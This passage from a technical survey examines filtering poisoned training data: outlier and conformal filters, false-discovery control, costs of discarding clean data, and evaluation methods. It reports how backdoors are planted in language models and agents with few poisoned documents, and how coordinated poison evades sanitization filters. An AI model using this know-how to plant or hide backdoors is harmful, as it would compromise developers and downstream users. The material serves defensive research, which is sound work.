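The minimum varies widely between attacks, so 250 documents is not a safe limit for all of them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Souly and colleagues' main experiments taught models only to produce gibberish, and that the models were much smaller than the leading ones. In their work on command-line agents, Hu and colleagues found an attack that needed more poisoned data. In a version with a rare string as the trigger, poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset made the agent issue the attacker's command on 20% of triggered prompts, counting a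 prompt if any of 32 tries succeeded. The rate was 0.8% with a tenth of that share, or 50,000 poisoned documents, and 1.4% with 2,500 documents. Each figure comes from a single training run.

The detection rate alone doesn't show whether a filter has stopped an attack. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested several filters on 3,401 training questions, about 340 of them poisoned. GraCeFul, an earlier filter that clusters samples by their gradients, missed between 35 and 39 of the poisoned questions, but the attacks never succeeded afterwards.

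The opposite happened when *TraceGuard*, a filter for image–text data, was tested against the ToxicTextCLIP attack. It caught a similar share of the poison, 91%, but the attack success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. The poison it missed was enough to sustain the attack. In a separate test, removing only the poison that TraceGuard had detected left the success rate at 79%, while removing all the poison cut it to 1.6%.

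For indiscriminate damage, the share of poison matters more. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on data with different shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage was roughly proportional to a power of the poison share, with an exponent that varied with model size and training time. This relationship has no threshold below which poison is harmless, so every reduction in the share left after filtering helps somewhat.

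### Controlling the share of false alarms

A defender can also set a limit on how much of the removed data is clean. The average share of clean samples among those a filter flags is called the false discovery rate, which counts as zero when the filter flags nothing. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical method, limits this rate to a chosen level q:

1. Compute the p-values of all m inspected samples and sort them from smallest to largest.
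2. Compare the i-th smallest p-value with i × q / m.
3. Find the largest i for which the p-value is at or below this limit.
4. Flag the samples with the i smallest p-values.

Suppose five samples have p-values of 0.03, 0.035, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.70, and q is 10%. The limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. The third p-value is the last one at or below its limit, so the procedure flags the first three samples, even though the first p-value is above its limit.

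Conformal p-values depend on one another because they all use the same reference set. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure works despite this dependence if the clean samples are independent of one another and of the reference data. The false discovery rate, averaged over possible reference sets, is then at most q times the clean share of the inspected set.

The main difficulty in filtering poisoned data is that the p-values have a minimum. With 1,000 reference samples, no p-value can be below 1/1,001. If the defender inspects 100,000 samples with q at 10%, the limit reaches 1/1,001 only at the 1,000th-smallest p-value. The procedure therefore flags either at least 1,000 samples or none.

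About 100 clean samples will outscore the whole reference set by chance. If 1,000 poisoned samples also outscore it, the procedure flags about 1,100 samples, of which roughly 9% are clean. If only 250 poisoned samples do, the total of about 350 is too small for the procedure to flag anything, so all the poisoned samples stay. An ordinary conformal filter with alpha at 1% would remove all 250, along with about 1,000 clean samples.

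To catch those 250 poisoned documents with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the defender would need about 3,600 reference samples. If the 250 were among 10 million documents, the defender would need about 360,000 reference samples, and every poisoned document would have to score higher than all of them.

Bates and colleagues also consider a correction that makes the procedure less conservative by estimating what share of the samples are clean. The correction helps when outliers are common, but it changes the limits by only about 1% when 99% of the data is clean.

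The procedure's caution is an advantage when the data contains no poison. Every flagged sample is then a false alarm, so with q at 10%, the chance that the procedure flags any sample at all is at most 10%. With 1,000 reference samples and 100,000 clean inspected ones, that chance is below 1 in 10,000. An ordinary filter with alpha at 1% would remove about 1,000 of the same inspected samples.

Bates and colleagues give the example of a bank that reviews suspicious transactions by hand. Each false alarm takes up staff time, so it makes sense to limit the share of flagged transactions that are false alarms. In automatic filtering, a false alarm removes only one clean training example, while missed poison can leave a backdoor in the model. A limit on the false positive rate usually suits this case better, even if most of the removed samples are clean.

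### What a 10% cut costs

Huang and colleagues scored 2.3 million image–caption pairs from CC3M with a variant of the local outlier factor, removed the 10% with the highest scores, and trained a new CLIP model on the rest. Poison made up between 0.01% and 0.1% of the data, so they discarded about 230,000 pairs to remove 230 to 2,300 poisoned ones. The table shows some of the results. Accuracy is the share of ImageNet test images that the model classified correctly without further training.

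| Attack | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100% | 0% | 17.0% | 16.2% |
| Small patch, captions unchanged | 95.0% | 0% | 17.1% | 16.7% |
| Photo filter | 78.7% | 9.6% | 16.7% | 16.1% |
| Blended picture | 75.9% | 0.6% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7% | 15.0% | 16.2% | 16.4% |
| One chosen image | 100% | 0% | 16.8% | 16.3% |

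Removing 10% of the data stopped most of the attacks and lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. Removing only 1% stopped the small-patch attack, and Huang and colleagues report that 5% was generally enough for the other triggers.

Accuracy fell more consistently in another test, in which Huang and colleagues froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its features to measure how much useful information they contain. On ImageNet, accuracy fell in all eight comparisons, usually by about one percentage point. In the worst case, with three triggers and a single target, average accuracy over seven datasets fell from 57.3% to 54.2%, and accuracy on food photographs fell from 54.4% to 47.1%. No model was trained on a random 90% of the data for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from having less data and how much from losing these particular images.

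CASCADE, the filter that calibrates on suspected poison, discarded about 6% of clean pairs, also with little effect on accuracy.

### Filtering data that contains no poison

Most datasets that a defender inspects may contain no poison, and removing samples from them only discards clean data. A conformal filter still removes about a fraction alpha of the samples. Filters that set their own cut-off can remove much more, because nothing limits their false positive rate.

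GradSentry, by Zhao and colleagues, filters fine-tuning data for language models. It computes how each sample would change the model's output layer and measures how evenly that change is spread over different directions. Poisoned samples tend to spread it more evenly, perhaps because the model has to learn the trigger from them as well as the normal task. GradSentry looks for two peaks in the distribution of scores and sets its cut-off in the valley between them. If it finds no clear second peak, it uses a fixed cut-off of 0.7.

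The table shows how much data GradSentry and two clustering filters removed from four sets of questions and answers that contained no poison.

| Dataset | GradSentry | CUBE | GraCeFul |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 10.6% | 20.6% | 47.5% |
| FreebaseQA | 0.1% | 33.8% | 4.3% |
| CoQA | 0.1% | 43.2% | 22.4% |
| NQ | 0.6% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| Average | 2.8% | 26.6% | 20.6% |

GradSentry scores each sample separately, so it avoids clustering's tendency to split clean data into groups. Many clean WebQA samples still had high scores, however. When Zhao and colleagues poisoned 10% of WebQA, GradSentry removed every poisoned sample, but more than 40% of the samples it removed were clean. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was still within two percentage points of the accuracy of a model trained without filtering.

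TraceGuard also determines how much to remove from each dataset. It ranks image–text pairs in several ways, for example by how often a phrase recurs or by whether pairs with similar images have similar text, and searches for a group that ranks high on several lists. Across 19 attack settings, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. When the researchers ran it on data with no poison, it removed 5% of a sample from CC3M, 10% of the training images from COCO (a set of captioned photographs) and 5% of COCO's validation images.

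TraceGuard removed 20% of a mixture containing equal numbers of pairs from these three sources and a fourth. It discarded 41.4% of the CC3M pairs but only 5.7% of the COCO validation pairs. CC3M pairs that had been typical of their own source were apparently unusual compared with pairs from the others. A single overall figure for clean loss would hide this difference between sources, just as it hides differences between classes.

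Adapting the amount removed helped against large attacks. When the BadCLIP++ attack poisoned 20% of the data, TraceGuard removed 20.1% of the samples, including all the poison, and reduced the attack success rate from 99.2% to 4.0%. Removing a fixed 5% of the samples left the rate at 97.6%.

At the four lower poison rates tested, all below 5%, TraceGuard removed 10% of the data but caught none of the poison, so the poisoned share of the remaining data rose. A 1% share, for example, would have become 1.1%. In the main test, however, TraceGuard caught all the BadCLIP++ poison when about 0.3% of the data was poisoned, so its success seems to depend on which clean samples are in the dataset as well as on how much poison there is.

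### Whether the discarded clean samples matter

An outlier filter removes the most unusual clean samples first. These could be junk that makes the model worse, or rare cases with few other examples in the training data.

Some of the removed pairs are certainly junk. Huang and colleagues inspected the highest-scoring images in CC3M and found many placeholders with the text "this image is no longer available", still paired with the original captions. They suggest that this is why filtering hardly affected accuracy. But they inspected only the top of the ranking, and the 10% cut removed about 230,000 pairs. The lower-ranked pairs among these may include many useful ones.

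*TraceGuard* compares targeted removal with removing the same number of random samples. Against the BadCLIP attack, accuracy was 58.3% after TraceGuard's filtering, 58.2% after random removal and 58.0% with no removal. The clean samples TraceGuard discarded, about 3.6% of the total, were therefore no more valuable than average ones for this test.

Filtering can also lower accuracy for reasons other than the loss of clean data. After TraceGuard filtered data poisoned by the Shadowcast attack, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 72.0%. When the researchers removed only the poison and kept every clean sample, it fell to 69.5%. The poison had apparently been helping the model on the ordinary test, so the drop doesn't show that the discarded clean samples were useful.

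Halder and colleagues make the theoretical case for keeping rare samples. They study heavy-tailed data, in which a few extreme examples carry much of the information, and a training method that caps how much any one example can contribute. Raising the cap preserves more information from extreme clean examples but lets each poisoned example do more damage.

As a simple case, suppose a share e of the data is poisoned, and the share of clean examples with a value above u is 1/u². Capping values at τ lowers the clean average by 1/τ, while poison that always reaches the cap adds about e × τ to the average. The two errors are equal when τ is 1/√e. With 1% poison, the best cap is therefore around 10, which affects 1% of clean examples. With 0.01% poison, it is around 100, which affects 0.01% of them. When the aim is to limit general damage, rarer poison justifies a gentler filter.

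That argument doesn't directly apply to backdoors, because a few hundred poisoned examples can be enough to create one, whatever their share of the training data. It also depends on extreme examples being informative, but many of the extreme images in CC3M were placeholders.

Average accuracy is a poor test of whether filtering harms rare cases. If a rare kind of image makes up 0.5% of a test set and accuracy on it falls from 60% to 30%, overall accuracy drops by only 0.15 percentage points. To detect this harm, a developer would have to choose rare groups in advance and compare accuracy on them after filtering with accuracy after removing the same number of samples at random. The CLIP, GradSentry and TraceGuard experiments report accuracy only for whole test sets, so they don't show whether filtering harms rare cases.

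### Alternatives to deletion

The defender can give a suspicious sample less weight in training instead of deleting it. In the example with 100,000 samples, suppose each flagged sample counts a tenth as much as an unflagged one. The training set then keeps the equivalent of 495 of the 4,950 flagged clean samples and 90 of the 900 flagged poisoned ones. The weighted share of poison is 0.20%, nearly double the 0.11% left after deletion.

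Even this may understate the risk from a backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. Reducing the weights makes each step smaller but doesn't reduce the number of steps. The experiments with fixed numbers of poisoned documents gave every document full weight, so they don't show how many a defender could safely keep at a tenth of the weight.

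Another option is to train on suspicious samples differently. SafeCLIP, which Huang and colleagues compared with filtering, does this by dividing the data into safe and risky parts. It kept accuracy at around 17% and stopped the small-patch attack completely, but the photo-filter attack still succeeded 54.5% of the time, and the attack on one chosen image succeeded every time.

Filtering out 10% of the data and adding a similar training objective worked better. Accuracy was between 17.4% and 17.9%, and no attack succeeded more than 0.3% of the time. The extra objective more than made up for the accuracy lost to filtering, so a developer who can change the training method may be able to remove more data.

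Human review could in principle restore clean samples that the filter removed by mistake. Checking the 5,850 flagged samples in the earlier example would take about 49 hours at 30 seconds each. Checking the 100,000 documents removed from the set of 10 million would take about 1,700 hours at a minute each.

Review can also return poisoned samples to the dataset. If the poison is clean-label and reviewers miss 86% of it, as annotators did in the study that Han and colleagues cite, they would put back 774 of the 900 poisoned samples that the filter removed. The dataset would then contain 874 poisoned samples instead of 100, and the retained contamination would be 0.88%, almost as high as before filtering.

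Reviewers can do more good by looking at a random sample of what the filter removed, without restoring individual items. A few hundred examples may be enough to reveal a repeated phrase or a patch in the same corner of many images. They may also show that the filter removed most of the night photographs, in which case the defender can collect more from a trusted source instead of returning suspicious ones to the training set.

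## Testing the filter against poison made to look normal

The conformal guarantee limits how much clean data the filter discards. To measure how much poison the filter catches, the defender has to plant poisoned samples and count how many it removes, because only the attacker knows which samples in a real dataset are poisoned.

### How to run the test

1. Run the filter on data known to be clean, and report the false positive rate for each class.
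2. Plant several kinds of poison, one at a time. Record the detection rate and the number of poisoned samples that stay.
3. Train models on the retained data with different random seeds. Measure the attack success rate and the accuracy on clean inputs.
4. Train comparison models with no filter, with a perfect filter that removes only the poison, and after removing the same number of samples at random.

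The clean test data must be separate from the reference set and go through the whole procedure, including any training on the inspected set. With 1,000 clean samples in a class and alpha at 1%, the filter should remove about ten, though the number could vary from 4 to 16 by chance. When Thebaud and colleagues ran their speech filter on recordings with no poison, it removed 5.45% of them, and accuracy fell from 94.56% to 93.76%.

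The planted poison should include wrong labels, clean-label alterations, and both obvious and faint triggers, and it should target both large and small classes. At least one attack should be designed to evade the filter's score. RPP and CASCADE both did worse against attackers who knew how these defenses worked.

Accuracy should be measured on clean inputs alone. Thebaud and colleagues also counted recordings containing the trigger, which made up a twelfth of their test set. Measured accuracy fell from 94.56% without poison to 86.91% with it, mostly because the attack succeeded on those recordings.

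Few published defences have gone through all these steps. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Only about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and most didn't discuss what the defence does when there is no attack. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which contain only small, simple images.

Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, which show why a test should measure both attack success and accuracy. Spectral signatures often preserved accuracy but left the backdoor working. Meta-Sift, a defence applied before training, stopped a clean-label attack on CIFAR-100, but accuracy fell below 10%. On the much larger ImageNet, Meta-Sift cut attack success to 1% or less and kept accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%.

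### When a high detection rate misleads

A filter's average detection rate across attacks can hide an attack that it mostly misses. If it catches 99% of the poison in nine attacks and 10% in a tenth, its average is about 90%, but an attacker who knows about the weakness will use the tenth.

The detection rate for a single attack can also mislead, as Thebaud and colleagues' speech experiments show. Each experiment used about 5,400 poisoned recordings, and without a filter every attack succeeded at least 98% of the time.

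| Filter | Trigger and target | Poison removed | Poisoned recordings left | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Clap, "left" | 70.27% | about 1,600 | 99.51% |
| Clustering | Clap, "left" | 99.72% | about 15 | 0.25% |
| Clustering | Clap, "on" | 99.80% | about 11 | 7.60% |
| Clustering, one class only | Clap, "on" | 99.80% | about 11 | 36.03% |
| Clustering | Music, "left" | 98.61% | about 75 | 20.83% |
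| Clustering | Bark, "left" | 97.56% | about 130 | 22.06% |

Spectral signatures removed 70% of the poison but had no effect on the attack. Removing 30% of the data at random gave the same attack success rate, 99.51%, and kept far more clean recordings.

The two results for "on" have the same detection rate, but the attack succeeded almost five times as often in one of them. Part of that gap may be chance, since the outcome varies between training runs when only a few poisoned samples remain. A defender therefore has to retrain, preferably several times, to learn whether a filter has worked.

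### Why no threshold catches matched poison

If the poisoned samples in a class have the same distribution of scores as the clean ones, any threshold removes the same fraction of both on average. To cut 500 poisoned samples to 100, the defender would have to delete 80% of the clean samples in the class too.

If the two distributions differ slightly, the filter can do slightly better. Within a class,

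detection rate ≤ false positive rate + Δ

where Δ is the largest difference, over all possible ranges or sets of scores, between the share of poisoned samples and the share of clean samples that fall in the set. If Δ is 10 percentage points and the false positive rate is 1%, the filter catches at most 11% of the poison.

This limit applies to both pooled and class-conditional thresholds. In the earlier two-class example, the pooled threshold would remove 18.7% of any poison that matched clean B samples, and the class-conditional threshold would remove 5%. The pooled threshold removes more of this poison only because it removes more of everything labelled B.

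An attacker can evade the filter completely by keeping every poisoned sample's score below the cut-off, even if those scores don't match the clean ones. More reference data doesn't help, because the threshold is already correct but the score doesn't separate poisoned samples from clean ones.

A different score may still separate the same samples. *TraceGuard* argues that many filters miss poison because they judge each image–text pair separately, while an attack depends on a pattern that many pairs share. Each pair can look ordinary even when the shared pattern is unusually common.

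The score was also the problem in the 2017 experiment where removing 5% of the images caught no poison. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* used about 600,000 photographs of faces. Its filter ignored the labels, so an ordinary photograph of one person labelled as another would score as normal.

In that paper, five poisoned samples were enough for a backdoor based on a single image, and around 50 were enough for one based on a pattern such as a pair of glasses. With five poisoned samples, removing 5% of samples at random would miss all of them 77% of the time, so catching none would be weak evidence against the score. With 50, random removal would miss them all only 8% of the time.

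### Worst-case limits for centroid filters

Testing a filter on known attacks can't rule out a better attack. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated limits on the damage from any attack that aims to raise the overall error of a two-class linear classifier. Their filter removed points that were too far from their class centroid, measured either in a straight line or along the line joining the two centroids.

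For any model θ, they define

U(θ) = average loss on the clean data + ε × highest loss of any point the filter would keep

where ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the data it receives. Whatever the attacker adds, that total can't exceed U(θ) for any θ, because every poisoned point must get past the filter. Losses are never negative, so the loss on the clean data alone can't exceed it either. If the defender can find one model with a low U, no attack can push the clean training loss above that value.

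Turning this into a limit on test error requires assuming that the training data is large enough for training and test losses to be similar, and that removing clean outliers does not change the model much.

When the filter knew the true centroids, poison equal to 30% of the clean data could raise error to at most 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and 10% for telling dogs from fish. The strongest attack the researchers found caused 4% error.

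The filter protected IMDB film reviews much less well. Poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error in classifying reviews as positive or negative from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true centroids. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the data's many irrelevant features. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, which gives an attacker many ways to do damage while keeping the poison close to the centroid.

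When the filter instead computed its centroids from the poisoned data, 30% poison raised the error from 1% to 40% on handwritten digits and from 1% to 22% on the dogs and fish. By moving the centroids, the poison had changed which points the filter would accept. This is strong evidence for building the score from trusted samples, although the IMDB result shows that trusted centroids alone may not be enough.

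A defender can calculate these limits only with clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using them to compare filters at the design stage. The limits also cover only overall error, not backdoors.

### Attacks that anticipate the filter

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five filters on linear classifiers. The filters' scores included distance to the class centroid, distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, and training loss. Each filter had a separate threshold for each class and removed the 5% of that class's samples with the highest scores.

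Existing attacks failed against these filters, so a defender who tested only those would have thought the filters worked. Koh and colleagues then designed attacks that took the filters into account. With 3% poisoned data, error rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam emails and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews.

The attacks succeeded because the poisoned points were coordinated. An outlier detector suits errors that arise independently, but an attacker can choose all the poisoned points together so that they make one another look normal. Poisoned points can also have low loss once the model has learned from them, so deleting high-loss samples doesn't reliably remove them.

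These conditions were hard for the defender because the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and the filters were fitted to the poisoned data. A filter that looked for neighbours only among trusted samples would keep poisoned points from passing just because they lie close to each other. It would still have to reject poisoned points that lie close to clean data, which the centroid filter failed to do on IMDB.

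The classifiers were also much simpler than current neural networks, so the error rates may not carry over. It still makes sense to test a filter against poison designed to get past it, because an attacker can adapt to any filter whose score is known. These tests can be quick, as one of the attacks took only 27 seconds to raise the Enron error to 17%.

Label flipping needs no such planning, but it did little damage in the tests by Steinhardt and colleagues. However, it partly got past the per-class filter that Paudice and colleagues tried on spam.

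### Recent tests

Filters still have trouble with poison that resembles ordinary data. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested six defences on poisoned training data for malware detectors. The poisoned files were valid programs whose features stayed close to those of normal samples. The filters among the defences removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, using scores that included spectral signatures, training loss and distance from the centroid. A few reduced the attack success rate in some cases, but it stayed high for most combinations of detector and defence.

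*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones from a set of mathematics problems for language models. The filters flagged 2% of the data, about as many examples as the attacker had added. Most versions of the filters caught no poison, and the best missed most of it, with an F1 score of 0.378. The poisoned examples were well-written questions and answers with no harmful content, so an anomaly score had little to detect.

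Knowing about an attack may not be enough to filter it out. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoning that can survive data-level defences, even in tests where the defenders knew the attack's method and target.

### When filtering and robust training are equivalent

These failures don't show that filtering is the wrong approach. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove that filtering out a backdoor and training a model that resists it are nearly equivalent problems. A method that solves one can be turned into a method that solves the other, under these conditions:

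- There are two classes, and some model of the type being trained labels every input correctly.
- Adding a trigger doesn't change an input's true label, and every poisoned sample has the wrong label.
- The defender knows the set of triggers that the attacker can choose from.
- The models aren't too flexible. Formally, their robust loss, which counts an input as an error if any allowed trigger makes the model misclassify it, has a finite VC dimension (a measure of how many samples the models can fit in arbitrary ways).
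- There is enough clean data for that level of flexibility.
- Poison makes up at most a third of the data when the defender starts from a filter, and at most a sixth when the defender starts from a robust training method.

If a filter keeps nearly all the clean data, and some model can fit the filtered set with low robust loss, then training for low robust loss on that set produces a model that resists the backdoor. Conversely, a robust model can be used to find the poison, because it gives a triggered stop sign its true label, which disagrees with the label "speed limit" in the training data.

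The theorem doesn't guarantee that an outlier score will find the poison. The filter it describes can use a trained model and knowledge of the possible triggers. It also leaves out clean-label attacks, because checking for disagreement with the label can't reveal a correctly labeled sample. Training for low robust loss may take too much computation, and defenders rarely know every trigger an attacker might use.

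Manoj and Blum also explain why a tiny share of poison can be enough to plant a backdoor. They define a model family's memorization capacity as the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs it can label arbitrarily while still labelling normal data correctly. In their setting, a backdoor is impossible if the capacity for triggered inputs is zero, but if it is at least one, an attacker can plant a backdoor with a number of poisoned samples that doesn't grow with the amount of clean data. This fits Souly and colleagues' results on language models.

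### The Conformal Separability Test

Esfandiari and colleagues make a stronger claim, that effective poisoning can always be detected. Their method, the Conformal Separability Test, compares a clean dataset D with a possibly poisoned version of it, P. To test an input x, it does the following:

1. For each possible label y, compute the conformal p-value of x with that label, once using D and once using P. A high p-value means the label looks plausible.
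2. Keep the lower of the two p-values for each label.
3. Take the highest of these values over all labels, and flag x if it is at or below a chosen level ε.

The test flags an input when no label is plausible under both datasets. The table gives an invented example for a stop sign with the attacker's sticker on it.

| Label | p-value using D | p-value using P | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
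| Stop | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Speed limit | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Warning | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The highest value in the last column is 0.02, which is below ε = 5%, so the test flags the sign. A stop sign without the sticker would pass, because "stop" would be plausible under both datasets.

The theorem relies on a definition of an effective attack that uses the same p-values as the test. At a level r, an attack is effective on an input if the target label has a p-value below r under D and is the only label with a p-value above r under P. By this definition, no label can be above r under both datasets, so the test must flag the input when ε is set to r.

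An attack can fool a model without meeting that definition at a useful value of ε. Suppose that under P, "speed limit" has a p-value of 0.30 and "stop" has 0.20. The model may well predict "speed limit", but "stop" is still plausible under both datasets, so the test misses the sign when ε is 5%. Raising ε to 20% would flag the sign, but it would also raise the paper's limit on the false alarm rate to 1 − (1 − 0.2)², or 36%.

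That limit, 1 − (1 − ε)², assumes that the two datasets are independent, but they aren't, because P is D with some samples altered. If 1% of 50,000 images are poisoned, the datasets share the other 49,500. The proof also adds the same test input to both datasets and then treats the results as independent, which they can be only if the input isn't random.

This part of the argument is easy to repair for clean data. If a clean input is exchangeable with each dataset, the chance that its true label gets a p-value at or below ε is at most ε for each one. The chance that this happens for at least one of the two datasets is then at most 2ε, whether or not the two events are independent. With ε at 5%, the limit rises only from 9.75% to 10%. However, once P contains poison, a clean input is no longer exchangeable with it, so the 2ε limit isn't guaranteed either.

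The theorem's limit on missed poison is much weaker. The chance of a label being plausible under both datasets is below (1 − ε)². Esfandiari and colleagues treat this as a limit on missed detections, but when ε is 5%, it would allow the test to miss 90% of triggered inputs.

### What the experiments detected

The test did far better than that in practice. Esfandiari and colleagues trained models on clean and poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, then tested 500 clean and 500 triggered images that neither model had seen. The table shows the results with ε at 5%.

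| Dataset and poison rate | Attack success rate | Triggered images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.002% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB, 0.01% | 87.8% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB, 1% | 100% | 1.7% | 0% |

The test caught nearly everything when the backdoor was strong, but it missed more when the backdoor was weaker but still effective. On GTSRB with 0.01% poison, the attack succeeded on 87.8% of images and the test missed 27.5%. If both figures describe the same set of images, at least 15% of them fooled the model and passed the test.

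The poison rates are hard to compare with those in other studies because the researchers chose new images to poison in each pass through the data, which an attacker who supplies a fixed dataset can't do. A rate of 0.002% is one CIFAR-10 image per pass, but over 200 passes the model saw about 200 poisoned images.

They also tried Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that slightly alters some training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen image. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 trials. With ε at 15%, the test had a miss rate of 9% and a false alarm rate of 3%. They applied the test to the image the attacker wanted misclassified, so it didn't show which training images had been altered.

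In all of these experiments, the researchers tested the method on new inputs, but a filter has to classify training examples. The poisoned model has already fitted those examples, which can change their p-values, and the researchers didn't test whether the method still works on them. The results are better evidence for screening inputs to a deployed model, where someone may present the trigger, than for filtering training data.

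In the experiments, the defender also had a clean copy of the entire training set. That defender could find the altered images by comparing the two copies, or just train on the clean one. Esfandiari and colleagues present the test as a way to protect a clean dataset from later tampering, but a defender with scraped data usually has only a small trusted sample, which may also contain some poison. Esfandiari and colleagues leave open how much clean data their test needs, and whether some attacks are impossible to detect without any.
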